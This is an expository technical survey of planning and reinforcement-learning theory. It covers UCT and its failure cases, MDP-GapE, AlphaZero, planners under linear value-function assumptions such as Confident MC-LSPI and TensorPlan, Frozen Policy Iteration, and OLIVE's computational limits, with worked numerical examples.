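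Suppose a machine pays Δ less than the best one on average. After 8 · ln t/Δ² plays, its bonus has fallen to Δ/2, and the gambler will choose it again only if one of the estimates is unusually far off. The number of plays wasted on it therefore grows only logarithmically. If Δ is 0.1, the gambler wastes at most about 11,000 of the first million plays on it. In general, no rule can achieve slower than logarithmic growth.

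### One iteration of UCT

UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) treats every state in the search tree as a separate bandit problem, with the actions as machines and the total reward from that point on as the payout. It is an early case of a learning rule reused for planning. It can also work with weaker access than sparse sampling, because it only simulates complete episodes from the current state. Each episode has four stages:

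1. Selection: starting from the root, UCT takes the action with the highest UCB1 score, samples the next state, and repeats this until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. Expansion: it adds the new state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays on from there, for example with random actions, until the episode ends. An evaluation function can replace this stage.
4. Backup: it updates the count and the average of every action it took inside the tree.

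Take a root state that UCT has visited 100 times, in a problem where total reward lies between 0 and 1. Since 2 · ln 100 is about 9.21, the scores are:

| Action | Visits | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 0.60 | √(9.21/60) = 0.39 | 0.99 |
| b | 30 | 0.50 | √(9.21/30) = 0.55 | 1.05 |
| c | 10 | 0.35 | √(9.21/10) = 0.96 | 1.31 |

UCT selects c, which has the lowest average but also the fewest visits. If the episode ends with a total reward of 1, the backup raises c's average to 4.5/11, or 0.41. If c's average had stayed at 0.35, UCT would have chosen it nine times in a row before moving on to b. When time runs out, UCT returns the action with the highest average.

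Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random two-player games, where it also chose the opponent's moves by looking for low values. The number of episodes it needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the length of the game, compared with B^D for a complete search. Growth was similar for alpha-beta search, the classical chess-program method that skips branches that cannot change the result. Choosing moves uniformly at random left a substantial error rate however long the search ran. These experiments give some evidence for the idea, but they used a bonus that varied with depth rather than the one in the paper's theorem.

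UCB1 is designed to keep regret low, but in a simulator only the final recommendation matters, so replaying an action that is already clearly the best has little use at the root. It is more useful deeper in the tree, because UCT estimates a state's value by averaging the returns of all the episodes that passed through it, and this average approaches the value of the best action only if most of those episodes took that action.

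### Why the bandit guarantee does not carry over

The average reward of an action in a search tree, unlike the average payout of a slot machine, changes as UCT learns, because it depends on which actions UCT chooses further down the tree. *POLY-HOOT* (2020) describes this drift as a major challenge in analysing any Monte Carlo tree search, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

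Suppose the best continuation after an action is worth 0.9, but the search has not found it yet and has averaged about 0.5 per episode from that action. After 1,000 visits to the action and 2,000 to its parent, the UCB1 bonus is √(2 · ln 2000/1000) = 0.12, so the action's score is 0.62, far below its true value of 0.9. The bonus accounts for sampling error when rewards come from a fixed distribution, but here the average is low because the search is still choosing poor actions further down the tree.

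Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a proof that accounts for the drift. By their theorem, the probability of recommending the wrong action falls to zero at a polynomial rate as the number of episodes grows. But Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a mistake. The proof applies a lemma that requires a kind of independence between episodes, which doesn't hold because each choice depends on earlier results. The proof also requires large deviations from the expected regret to be exponentially rare, and earlier work had shown that this is not true of UCB1 even with ordinary slot machines.

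Shah and colleagues fixed the argument by using a larger bonus, proportional to t^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where t is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of visits to the action. If the value estimates at the leaves are off by at most e, the error at the root after N episodes is at most a fraction of e plus a term of order 1/√N. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), this analysis covers deterministic transitions, and Cömer and colleagues extended it to random ones in 2025.

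### A chain on which UCT almost never succeeds

A search that converges in the limit can still take a very long time to do so. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a simple problem on which UCT is extraordinarily slow. At each of 20 steps, the agent can go forward or leave. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going forward all 20 times gives a reward of 1.

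Until UCT reaches the end for the first time, going forward looks at least 0.05 worse than leaving at every step. It goes forward only when the bonus, √(2 · ln N/n), is at least 0.05, where N is the number of visits to the current state and n is the number of times UCT has gone forward from it. N must therefore be at least e^(n/800), so the number of visits a state needs grows exponentially with the number of times UCT has to reach the next state.

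Near the end of the chain, the counts are too small for this exponential to have any effect. The original proof overlooked this, and Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected it in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. They show that the visits at least double with every step back towards the start, until they are large enough for the exponential to take effect. With 20 steps, UCT must visit the state four steps from the start at least 32,768 times before it first finds the reward of 1. The state three steps from the start needs at least e^41 visits, or about 6 × 10^17, and the state two steps from the start needs a number of visits with more than 300 trillion digits.

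Random actions would find the reward in about a million episodes. The larger bonus in the repaired analysis does not remove the problem. Coquelin and Munos had already considered a bonus with the same exponents, and for a chain of 32 steps the corrected formula gives at least 2^1024 episodes, or about 10^308. Trying every sequence of 32 moves would take about 4 billion episodes. Orseau and Munos note that a planner could avoid the problem by never revisiting a finished branch, since nothing in the chain is random. Their bounds apply to versions that keep returning to the same branches.

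The optimistic learner in the combination lock avoided this problem because backward induction passed its optimistic values for untried actions back to the start. UCT instead passes back averages of the returns it has observed, so a promising but untried action deep in the tree has almost no effect on the scores near the root.

Coquelin and Munos therefore suggest passing the upper bounds themselves up the tree. In their version, flat UCB, only the leaves have averages and bonuses, and every other state takes the largest bound among its children. With high probability, flat UCB's total regret stays below a constant of order 2^D/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the depth of the tree and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best leaf and any worse one. This is still exponential in the depth, which is unavoidable in the worst case, but far smaller than the figures for UCT.

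### MDP-GapE and the value of clear differences

Later planners combine valid bounds with a search that concentrates on the difficult decisions. Jonsson and colleagues' MDP-GapE keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every action it has tried. It computes them with the Bellman equation, using the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the samples for the upper bound and the least favourable for the lower.

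At the root, the planner compares its current favourite with the strongest challenger, the other action with the highest upper bound. It simulates whichever of the two has the wider gap between its bounds. After the first action, it always chooses the action with the highest upper bound. It stops when the challenger's upper bound exceeds the favourite's lower bound by no more than ε. Unlike UCT, it uses a rule for identifying the best action at the root and optimism only below it.

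The number of episodes it needs depends on the gaps, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. Up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on B, the bound is the sum over all first actions of

(AB)^(H−1) / (the largest of the action's own gap, the smallest gap at the root, and ε)²

If ε and the smallest gap are both at most 0.1, an action with a gap of 0.5 contributes 1/25 as much to the bound as one with a gap of 0.1. The bound still contains the factor (AB)^(H−1), so it is exponential in the horizon even when the gaps at the root are large.

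In practice the savings can be large. Jonsson and colleagues tested MDP-GapE on 200 random MDPs with 200 states, five actions and two possible next states per action, using a discount factor of 0.7:

| Permitted error ε | Depth H | MDP-GapE, median calls | Sparse sampling, calls by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6,300 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 55,000 | 1 × 10^13 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 340,000 | 3 × 10^16 |

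The recommended action was within the permitted error in every run, although the planner used narrower bounds than the theorem requires. However, the problems' transition tables have only 2,000 nonzero entries, so value iteration could solve them almost immediately. The experiment shows how much an adaptive tree search can save over a uniform one, but not that it can handle large problems.

Grill, Valko and Munos took another approach in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2016). Their planner, TrailBlazer, has a smaller bound on the number of samples when fewer actions are nearly optimal in a typical state. With γ = 0.7, five actions per state and two next states per action, the bound is roughly 1/ε² if each state has one good action, and about 1/ε^6.5 if all five are equally good. But when Jonsson and colleagues ran TrailBlazer on their test problems, it did not finish.

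Guarantees for games also remain limited. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives what it describes as the first guarantees for a search that must choose a move in a two-player game after a fixed number of simulations. These guarantees cover trees two moves deep.

### AlphaZero

The best-known tree search programs rely on learned knowledge instead of such guarantees. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and is given the exact rules. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is, and a value v, which predicts the result of the game.

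The value takes over the simulation stage. When the search reaches a new position, it does not play on to the end of the game, but evaluates the position with the network and backs up v. The move probabilities go into the bonus. As Orseau and Munos write it, the score of a move is

average value + C · P · √N / (n + 1)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C is a small constant such as 2 or 4.

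With the counts from the UCT example, C = 2, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a, b and c, the bonuses are all close to 0.2. The scores are 0.80, 0.69 and 0.53, so the search selects a, whereas UCB1 selected c. If the network had given c a probability of 0.5, c's score would have been 1.26. The search can therefore go much longer than UCT without selecting moves to which the network gives a low probability.

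The network learns from the search. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, choosing each move by tree search. Training then adjusts the network so that v predicts the final result and the move probabilities match those from the search, which are based on how often it visited each move. The improved network guides the next games. Because the games follow the exact rules, each one ends with a real win, draw or loss, which keeps the learning from drifting away from the actual game.

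In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew two and lost eight. At one minute per move, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million chess positions per move (80,000 per second), and Stockfish about 4.2 billion (70 million per second). AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPU chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so we can't tell from the number of positions which program did less computation.

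AlphaZero's network reduces both A and H in A^H. With good move probabilities, the search considers fewer moves per position, and with a good value estimate, it can stop long before the end of the game. A search ten moves deep has about 6 × 10^14 lines if it considers 30 moves per position, but about 59,000 if it considers three.

In return, each position takes more computation, because the program has to run a large neural network instead of just applying the rules. In the earlier cost formula, most of the work moves from simulator calls to the learner's own computation. The program also needs a lot of training before its first real game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 TPUs generated games and another 64 trained the network. Self-play alone therefore took about 20,000 chip-hours, as much chip time as playing 300,000 moves with four chips and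 one minute per move (though the chips may not have been of the same generation). This training is worthwhile if the program will play many games, since it can reuse the network in all of them.

The network alone is also an executable policy, because it can suggest a move without simulation, but the full program needs the rules at every move. MuZero, a later program, searches with learned dynamics instead of known rules.

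All of this is consistent with the lower bound. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, a network would have nothing to learn from, because the other leaves contain no information about where the reward is. Learned values help only if the values of positions follow some pattern, such as similar positions tending to have similar values. Orseau and Munos also show that AlphaZero's selection rule fails on the 20-step chain if the network considers both actions equally likely. With C · P = 2, their formula implies that the search needs at least 2^256 (about 10^77) episodes to find the reward of 1.

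Shah and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified variant of AlphaZero that replaces the neural network with nearest-neighbour prediction, which estimates a state's value from the most similar states already searched. If a state consists of d numbers, the method learns V* to within ε from about 1/ε^(d+4) samples, and no method can do it with fewer than about 1/ε^(d+2) under the same assumptions. For the robot arm with 60 numbers and ε = 0.1, this method needs about 10^64 samples, and any method needs at least about 10^62. Assuming only that similar states have similar values is therefore not enough for large problems. RVFS, a method related to tree search that also learns values and has provable guarantees, relies on stronger assumptions about the value function.

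## Planning with linear value functions: Confident MC-LSPI, TensorPlan and an exponential lower bound

One of the oldest assumptions that goes beyond "similar states have similar values" is that values are weighted sums of known features. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, trace it to experiments by Bellman and others in the 1960s. In backgammon, the features might include the number of pieces on each point and the number of exposed pieces. A feature map φ turns a state s and an action a into d such numbers, and the value is

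Q(s, a) = w₁ · φ₁(s, a) + … + w_d · φ_d(s, a), or w · φ(s, a) for short

A program computes the features, and the planner has to find the weights. With 100 features, there are 100 weights to find, whether the problem has a thousand states or infinitely many. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

There are only d unknowns, but whether a planner can succeed with little more than d measurements depends on which values are linear. The assumption that helps the planner most is that every policy π has linear action values Q^π(s, a), with weights that depend on π. Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. A weaker assumption is that only Q* is linear. A third is that only V* is linear, in features of states instead of state-action pairs. Theorists call all three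 assumptions linear realizability.

### Confident MC-LSPI

If every policy has linear values, a planner can run policy iteration with d weights in place of a table. Confident MC-LSPI (for "Monte Carlo least-squares policy iteration"), which Yin and colleagues introduced, does this with a local simulator. It keeps a core set of state-action pairs, starting with actions in the start state, and repeats three steps:

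1. From each core pair, simulate the current policy m times for n steps and average the discounted rewards. This estimates Q^π for that pair.
2. Find the weights w that fit these estimates best by least squares.
3. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the largest w · φ(s, a) in every state.

The weak point is the fit. Suppose there are two features and the core set contains a single pair with features (1, 0). The rollouts then reveal the first weight and nothing about the second, so the prediction for a pair with features (0, 1) is worthless. The planner detects such cases by computing

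u(φ) = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ

where the rows of Φ are the features of the core pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that ensures the inverse exists. In every state that a rollout reaches, the planner computes u for each action. If any result exceeds 1, the planner abandons the rollout, adds that pair to the core set and restarts policy iteration from the beginning.

In the example with λ = 0.01, a pair with features (1, 0) has u = 0.99 and passes the test. The pair (0, 1) has u = 100 and joins the core set. Even (0.9, 0.05) fails the test, with u = 1.05, because a small component in an unexplored direction makes the prediction unreliable. The theorem assumes that features have length at most 1, so once both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the core set, every pair passes.

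The core set stays small because there are only d directions to explore. When the planner adds a pair with u above 1, the determinant of ΦᵀΦ + λI grows by a factor of 1 + u, so it more than doubles. The determinant starts at λ^d and, if features have length at most 1, cannot exceed (λ + n/d)^d after n additions, so n is at most d · log₂(1 + n/(λd)). With d = 10 and λ = 0.01, the planner adds at most about 100 pairs, however many states there are. The theorem requires a much smaller λ, but the bound grows only logarithmically in 1/λ.

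Earlier planners under the same assumption also used core sets, but they chose the state-action pairs in advance from a list of every pair's features. Making and processing that list takes time at least proportional to the number of states. Confident MC-LSPI finds its core set during the rollouts, so it needs only a local simulator.

The standard analysis of policy iteration requires accurate values in all states, but the planner's fit is accurate only where u is small. To prove the planner's guarantee, Yin and colleagues therefore compare it with an imaginary planner that uses the true Q^π wherever u is too large. In the final run of policy iteration, no rollout meets such a state. If the transitions are deterministic, the two planners then behave identically from the start state for the length of a rollout, so the standard guarantee also applies to the real planner. With random transitions,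 the same holds with high probability.

### What the planner costs

If the core set grows to about d pairs, the planner restarts about d times. Each run takes K rounds of policy iteration, with m rollouts of n steps from each of about d pairs, for a total of d² × K × m × n simulator calls. With the values of K, m and n from the theorem, this comes to

d³ × H⁸/κ² calls

for a loss of at most κ from the start state, up to constants and logarithms. With d = 10, H = 10 and κ = 1, that is 10^11 calls. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 256, which is steep, but for a tree search it would square the cost.

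The computation between calls is also modest. At each step, the planner computes u for every action, which takes about d² operations per action, or about 500 in total with ten features and five actions. The remaining work is inverting d × d matrices. Confident MC-LSPI is therefore efficient in both queries and computation. It also returns an executable policy, because choosing an action requires only the features of the current state and the d weights.

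Checking every action becomes a problem when each action is a combination of smaller ones. Ten robots with five moves each have 5^10, or nearly 10 million, joint actions. In *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023) assume that the planner has a fast routine for finding the action with the largest w · φ(s, a). Finding the action with the largest u is harder because u is quadratic in the features, so they replace the exact test with one that needs only polynomially many calls to the routine. This increases the number of simulator calls by a factor of d. If the features are sums of separate features for each robot, the routine can pick the best move for each robot separately, which takes 50 evaluations instead of nearly 10 million.

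### Values that are only approximately linear

In practice, value functions are rarely exactly linear. Suppose the best linear fit is off by at most ε for every policy. Least squares can magnify this error, because the prediction for a new pair combines the errors of all the core pairs. If u is at most 1 and there are about d core pairs, the error grows by a factor of at most about √d. Policy iteration magnifies the error further, so the final loss of Confident MC-LSPI is on the order of ε × √d × H².

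One factor of H comes from switching actions too readily. Ordinary policy iteration takes whichever action has the highest estimate, even if the difference is smaller than the estimation error, so a new policy can be worse than the old one. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version that changes the action in a state only when the improvement is certain. If each estimate is accurate to within 0.1 and the current action's estimate is 5.0, it switches to an action estimated at 5.3 but not to one at 5.15. The paper's planner, CAPI-QPI-Plan, reduces the loss to the order of ε × √d × H.

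Confident MC-Politex, a second planner from Yin and colleagues, already had this smaller loss. It changes its policy gradually, by giving more probability to actions with high estimates in all rounds so far, and so needs many more rounds. For d = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bounds are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Planner | Simulator calls | Example | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
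| Confident MC-LSPI | d²H⁴/ε² | 10^14 | ε√d · H² | 1 |
| Confident MC-Politex | dH⁵/ε⁴ | 10^19 | ε√d · H | 0.1 |
| CAPI-QPI-Plan | dH⁴/ε² | 10^12 | ε√d · H | 0.1 |

In exchange for its savings, CAPI-QPI-Plan produces a final policy that takes d² × H times as much computation to run. An action may date from any earlier round, so the policy has to keep information from those rounds. The policy can still be run, but in the example with five actions, choosing an action takes on the order of 50 million operations instead of 500.

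Removing the remaining factor of √d takes a number of simulator calls exponential in d. Weisz and colleagues prove that any planner with a loss of at most α needs at least exp(c × d × ε² × H²/α²) calls for some constant c, even with a global simulator. The exponent is constant at a loss of ε × √d × H, but proportional to d at a loss of ε × H.

### A linear Q* hidden among exponentially many actions

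Weisz and colleagues proved in 2020 that a linear Q* is not enough for efficient planning, even though an agent that knows Q* can act optimally. In the worst case, a planner whose loss is at most 9/128 needs a number of simulator calls exponential in the smaller of d and H. This holds even if the planner has a global simulator and can look up all the features in advance.

Their construction relies on the fact that a d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many vectors at nearly right angles to one another, but only d at exact right angles. If the inner product of any two different unit vectors may be as large as 1/4, at least e^(d/128) of them fit, which is more than 10^33 for d = 10,000.

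Each action's features are built around one of these vectors. One secret action a* is the best in every state, and the weights of Q* are proportional to its vector. The inner product of a vector with itself is 1, and with any other vector in the collection it is close to 0, so a* has a clearly higher value than the other actions, whose values are nearly equal.

The states form a tree. Taking a* gives a reward and leads to an exit lane without further rewards. Any other action leads one level deeper and gives no reward except at the last step, so it only postpones a*, whose reward is smaller at each later step. (The exit lane and some rescaling of the features ensure that a linear Q* satisfies the Bellman equation.) At the first step, a* is better than every other action by at least 1/4. By the last step, the differences are exponentially small in H, and the other actions give random rewards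 that are nearly always 0 and very occasionally 1.

This leaves the planner two ways to find a*. It can try the actions one by one, and the first call with a* reveals it. But the number of actions is exponential in d, and if the planner makes only a quarter as many calls as there are actions, some action has at least a 3/4 chance of never being tried. The planner can also try to work out the weights from the rewards at the last step, but the signal there is so weak that this takes a number of samples exponential in H.

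The lower bound is asymptotic, and its constants are weak. With 1,000 dimensions, the construction has only about 2,500 actions, so little follows for problems with a few dozen features. Still, the result shows that no general planner can be efficient under this assumption. The bound does not apply to Confident MC-LSPI, which assumes that every policy has linear values. The hard example violates that assumption. If the assumption held there, Confident MC-LSPI would find a good policy with polynomially many calls.

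Two changes to the example make efficient planning possible. The first is to remove the noise by making the rewards deterministic, as the transitions already are. Weisz and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy then makes at most d suboptimal choices in any number of episodes. The second is to require that the best action in every state beats all others by a fixed margin, which rules out the tiny differences near the end.

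With such a margin, access to the model can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. According to Yin and colleagues, Li and others gave a planner that uses a local simulator and needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial computation, while Wang and others proved that a learner restricted to ordinary episodes can need exponentially many.

### TensorPlan

The construction needs exponentially many actions, so it leaves open whether planning is easier with few. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) showed that it is, at least in the number of queries. Its planner, TensorPlan, uses a local simulator and assumes that V*(s) = θ* · φ(s) for some unknown weights θ*. Even a planner that knows V* has to try each action in the simulator to find which leads to the best states, so the number of actions has to be small.

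TensorPlan guesses the weights and tests the guess. It begins with all weight vectors up to a certain length and picks the one that predicts the highest value for the start state. If these weights θ describe the values of some deterministic policy, then in every state at least one action must satisfy

θ · φ(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · θ · φ(s′)

In words, the predicted value has to equal the reward plus the average predicted value of the next state. The planner samples every action several times and estimates the difference between the two sides for each. It then takes the action with the smallest difference. If every action in some state has a clear difference, the guess is wrong. TensorPlan then rules out all weights that fail in that state and makes a new optimistic guess from those that remain.

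If the guess passes enough rollouts, the policy that follows the consistent actions is nearly optimal. At each step, the expected reward equals the drop in predicted value from one state to the next. Over an episode, these drops add up to the predicted value of the start state, because the predicted value after the last step is zero. The policy therefore earns roughly the value predicted for the start state. That prediction was at least V*, because the true weights θ* always pass the test and are never ruled out. The optimistic learner in the combination lock works for the same reason.

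It remains to limit the number of failures. The difference between the two sides of the equation is linear in the weights for each action, but the condition that *some* action has a difference of zero is not linear. TensorPlan's analysis uses the fact that at least one of several numbers is zero exactly if their product is zero. With one feature and two actions, the condition has the form

(a + bθ)(c + eθ) = ac + (ae + bc) · θ + be · θ² = 0

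This is linear in the list (1, θ, θ²). In general, the product of A differences is linear in the list of all products of A entries from (1, θ₁, …, θ_d), which has (d + 1)^A entries. Mathematicians call such a list a tensor.

Each failed test adds one linear equation for this list. The failed guess satisfied all the earlier equations but violates the new one, so the new equation is independent of them. At most (d + 1)^A equations can be independent, and Szepesvári gives this number as the limit on failures if the planner can measure the differences exactly. For d = 10, the limit is 11³ = 1,331 with three actions and 11^10, or about 2.6 × 10^10, with ten actions. With noisy estimates, the limit is of the order of A × d^A, up to logarithms.

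The full query bound is far larger, because each test has to be very accurate. Its dominant term grows as H^(4(A+1)). With d = 10, A = 3, H = 10, a permitted loss of 1 and weight vectors of length up to 10, the formula gives about 7 × 10^32 calls. If the problem were deterministic, trying all 3^10 = 59,049 action sequences would be much faster, and the formula falls below 3^H only when the horizon exceeds roughly 100 steps. The formula is only an upper bound, so TensorPlan may need far fewer calls. The bound matters because it rules out exponential growth in H and d when the number of actions is fixed.

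A small number of actions does seem to matter. Weisz and colleagues give an example whose states are lists of d numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. An action raises or lowers one number by 1, and every step has a reward of −1 until the agent stops at a secret state s*, which contains no zeros. The optimal value of state s is minus its distance from s*, which equals s · s* − d and is therefore linear. A planner can do little better than check the 2^d possible choices of s* one by one, although there are only about 2d actions. This example has an infinite horizon without discounting, so it does not directly apply to the fixed-horizon problems TensorPlan solves.

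### The computation that TensorPlan leaves open

The query bound does not count the computation needed to choose the next guess. TensorPlan has to search all the weights that satisfy a set of polynomial equations of degree A, which can number in the thousands or billions, and find the ones that predict the highest value. Weisz and colleagues left open whether it can do this in polynomial time. A later proof that learning is NP-hard even when both V* and Q* are linear makes that unlikely. TensorPlan also needs the simulator every time it acts, to test which action is consistent with its weights.

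The computation becomes manageable when the planner has some additional information. *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (Shariff and Szepesvári, 2020) also assumes that V* is linear, but gives the planner a set of core states and assumes that every other state's features are a weighted average of the core states' features. The value of any state is then the same weighted average of the core states' values, so estimating it this way gives an error no larger than the largest error at a core state.

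Their planner starts from the linear programme for tables and replaces the unknown v(s) with θ · φ(s). This reduces the unknowns from S to d but leaves S × A constraints, so the planner keeps only those for the core states and the current state. With m core states, (m + 1) × A constraints remain, and the planner can find a good action in time polynomial in m, d, A and H.

The difficulty is finding the core states. Without further structure, a planner would have to look at the features of every state, and for some feature maps the smallest core set contains every state. For example, if the features are points on a circle, no point is a weighted average of the others. Confident MC-LSPI can use a much smaller core set because it also allows extrapolation, with weights that may be negative, and limits the resulting error with the test on u. But it assumes that every policy's value function is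 linear in the features.

### Learning the same problems without resets

Confident MC-LSPI depends heavily on resets. Whenever it changes its policy, the returns it has collected become outdated, so it resets to every core pair to collect new ones. A learner restricted to ordinary episodes cannot do this. If the start state is random and there are many states, it may never see the same state twice.

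Such a learner can still succeed with few samples. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that Weisz and others gave the first such algorithm in 2023, with polynomial sample complexity for problems in which every policy has a linear value function. But the algorithm has to search a complicated set of hypotheses for the most optimistic one, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. A 2025 algorithm by Mhammedi replaces the search with calls to a classification routine, which may have to solve an NP-hard problem. Polynomial-time algorithms were known only for planners with a simulator.

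In March 2026, Ke and colleagues closed this gap for deterministic transitions, while allowing random rewards and start states. Their algorithm, Frozen Policy Iteration, avoids outdated data instead of replacing it. It uses nearly the same uncertainty test as Confident MC-LSPI. In each state, the learner takes an uncertain action if there is one, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. After the episode, it stores only the last uncertain action it took, the state in which it took it, and the total reward from that step on.

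In all the states after that step, every action passed the test. From then on, the learner computes the estimates for those states only from the data it had when they first passed, which fixes its choices there. Because the transitions are deterministic, any later policy that takes the stored action will go through the same states and make the same choices. The stored return therefore remains a valid sample for every later policy, and the learner never has to collect a new one.

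Frozen Policy Iteration has a loss above ε in at most on the order of d²H⁴/ε² episodes, and its computation is polynomial too. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, running it inside a model takes up to about a million episodes, or 10 million simulator calls. The corresponding bounds are 10^11 for Confident MC-LSPI and 10^8 for CAPI-QPI-Plan. These are upper bounds, and the latter two planners also handle random transitions and use discounting. Still, Frozen Policy Iteration was designed to save samples in the world, and it is also a good planner even though it doesn't use resets.

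Many simulators meet the condition on transitions. Ke and colleagues mention classical control tasks, the MuJoCo physics environments and Atari games without added randomness, where most of the chance is in the start state. They tested the algorithm on two small balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, and it did better with freezing than without. It is unclear whether the features made all values linear in these tasks, so the experiment mainly shows that the method is simple enough to run.

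The argument fails when transitions are random, because an episode follows only one of the possible continuations after an action. Every state in the episode may have passed the test while other states that could follow the same action have not. The learner's choices in those other states can still change, and then the stored return no longer matches the policy. Extending the method to random transitions remains an open problem.

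### Linear Bellman completeness

Progress under another common assumption has run into the same obstacle. An MDP is linear Bellman complete if one step of value iteration turns every linear function into another linear function. That is, for any weights θ, there are weights θ′ such that for every state s and action a

θ′ · φ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (the largest θ · φ(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

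This is a natural condition for value iteration, just as linear values for every policy are for policy iteration. It covers the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering. Ke and colleagues stress that adding a feature can break the condition, because it then has to hold for all the new functions that use the feature. Adding features cannot break the assumption that every policy has linear values.

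A planner with a global simulator and a core set can handle this case in polynomial time. According to Szepesvári, it samples the right-hand side at the core pairs, fits θ′ by least squares and repeats. A learner without resets must first find policies that lead to informative states. Adding a bonus for rarely visited directions, as UCB-VI does for rarely tried table entries, does not work here. The usual bonuses are quadratic in the features, so the next step of value iteration may no longer give a linear function.

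*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gave a learner with polynomial sample complexity and computation for deterministic transitions, again with random rewards and start states. Earlier efficient algorithms needed either time exponential in the number of actions or a routine that optimises over the features of all states and actions. The new algorithm only needs a routine that finds the best action in a given state for given weights, which is easy if the actions are few enough to list.

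The learner explores one step of the horizon at a time. For each step, it tracks the set of feature directions it knows how to reach. It invents a reward for moving in a direction outside this set and uses value iteration to find a policy that maximises this reward. If the policy reaches new features often enough, the learner adds a direction to the set, which can happen at most d times per step. Once it has covered the directions that matter, it estimates the real rewards by regression and runs value iteration on the estimates.

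This method also needs deterministic transitions. Since the learner knows the invented rewards exactly and the next state is not random, the regressions during exploration have no noise, and least squares gives exact answers for nearly all start states. With random transitions, small errors at one step could grow at the next, and the learner could not safely ignore hard-to-reach states, unlike in some simpler models. For random transitions and many actions, no one has yet found a learner that is efficient in both samples and computation.

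## Sample-efficient learners that cannot run in polynomial time: OLIVE and the satisfiability reduction

For many large problems, researchers have found learners that need few samples, but they haven't found a fast way to run them. Someone may still find one unless a proof rules it out. Proofs have ruled one out for OLIVE, a very general sample-efficient learner, and for every algorithm that relies only on V* and Q* being linear.

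### How OLIVE eliminates value functions

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, introduced OLIVE, short for "Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination". It starts with a list of N candidate functions, one of which is Q*. Each candidate f defines a policy, which takes the action with the highest f in every state, and also predicts how much that policy will earn from the start. OLIVE repeats four steps:

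1. Choose the remaining candidate f that predicts the highest value for the start state.
2. Run its policy for a number of episodes. If the policy earns about as much as f predicts, return it.
3. Otherwise, find a step of the episode at which f has a large average Bellman error. This is the average of f(s, a) − r − f(s′, a′), where a and a′ are the actions that f's policy takes in s and s′.
4. Run the policy again, but with a random action at that step. Use these episodes to estimate the average Bellman error of every remaining candidate at the same step, and remove those whose error is clearly not zero.

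Step 3 always finds such an error because f(s′, a′) at one step cancels against f(s, a) at the next, so the errors add up to the difference between what f predicts and what its policy earns. If f predicts 0.9 and the policy earns 0.5 over four steps, the average errors at those steps add up to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more.

Q* has an average error of zero on any collection of states, so OLIVE never removes it, except because of sampling noise. The policy OLIVE returns is therefore nearly optimal, by the same argument as for TensorPlan.

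The number of rounds depends on the Bellman rank, M. Each step has a matrix with a row for every candidate and a column for every policy that could collect the data, where each entry is the candidate's average error on that data. M is the largest rank among these matrices. A candidate that fails in a new round has passed the tests from all earlier rounds, so each new column is linearly independent of the earlier ones. Without noise, OLIVE therefore stops after at most M failures per step. With finitely many states, M is at most the number of states, but it can also be small when there are infinitely many, for example if the agent sees camera images that depend on a few hidden states.

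With A actions and total reward between 0 and 1, OLIVE needs on the order of M² × H³ × A × log N/ε² episodes. Raising N from a million candidates to a trillion only doubles log N but multiplies the work of checking every candidate by a million. Jiang and colleagues call this computation OLIVE's biggest drawback.

### An optimistic choice that is NP-hard

The most obvious way to run OLIVE is to check the candidates one by one, but a program might instead find the best candidate with standard optimisation routines, just as regression finds the best linear function without listing them all. Theorists call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it takes polynomial time when each call to such a routine counts as one step.

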